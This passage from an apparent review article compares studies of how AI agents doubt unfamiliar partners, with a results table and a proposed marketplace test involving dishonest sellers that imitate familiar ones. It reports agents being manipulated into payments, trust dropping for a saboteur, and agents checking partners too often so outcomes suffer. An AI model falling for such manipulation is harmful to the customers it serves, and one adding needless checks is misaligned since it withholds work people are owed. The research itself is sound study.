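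In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence. This corrected some mistakes but caused new ones, so at least some of the difficulty was in choosing an action rather than forming a belief. GPT-5.6 Sol did both well, which shows that a language model can do so when it knows the rules, but an agent facing a real stranger has no list of possible behaviours to work from.

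Frequent checking may be a habit rather than a sign of doubt. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) separates the two by comparing how much a model pays to verify a partner's work with how much it pays when it has no memory of that partner. The difference measures how much the partner's record has changed the model's trust.

### What the experiments leave untested

The table shows which parts of the chain from doubt to benefit the main experiments tested.

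| Study | Did doubt rise with unfamiliarity? | Did doubt change behaviour? | Did the change help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Yes, when people departed from the model | Yes, the drone changed its route | Yes, with more distance or faster trips |
| Li and colleagues | Only cooperative and compromised types | Yes, compared with a team without estimates | Yes, higher rewards under attack |
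| Lee and colleagues | Surprise came from the warehouse | Robots shared it in messages | Only when combined with another message |
| Smith and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Scores don't isolate caution |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not measured | Some models resisted manipulation, but the reason is unclear | Fewer payments to manipulators, with no test of genuine claims |
| Sarker and colleagues | Trust fell for a saboteur | Not enough to help without guidance | Yes, with guidance |
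| Chu and Huang | Not tested, because the rules were known | Yes, but often too much | Often not, because of unnecessary checks |

Only Fisac and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar but harmless behaviour leads to doubt and then to useful caution, and their walkers couldn't react to the drone. The language-model studies didn't vary how unfamiliar a co-player was while keeping its intentions the same, so they can't show whether an agent became careful because the co-player was unfamiliar or because there were signs of harm.

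The marketplace could provide such a test. Researchers could train an assistant with one group of sellers, then introduce honest sellers who negotiate in new ways and dishonest sellers who imitate familiar ones. They could ask the assistant how much it trusts each seller, record how much it pays for checks, and compare its customers' results with those of an assistant that always checks equally often. An assistant with useful doubts would check the new honest sellers at first, then stop as their honesty became clear. Researchers could use the imitators to measure how much harm the assistant misses when a dishonest seller looks familiar.
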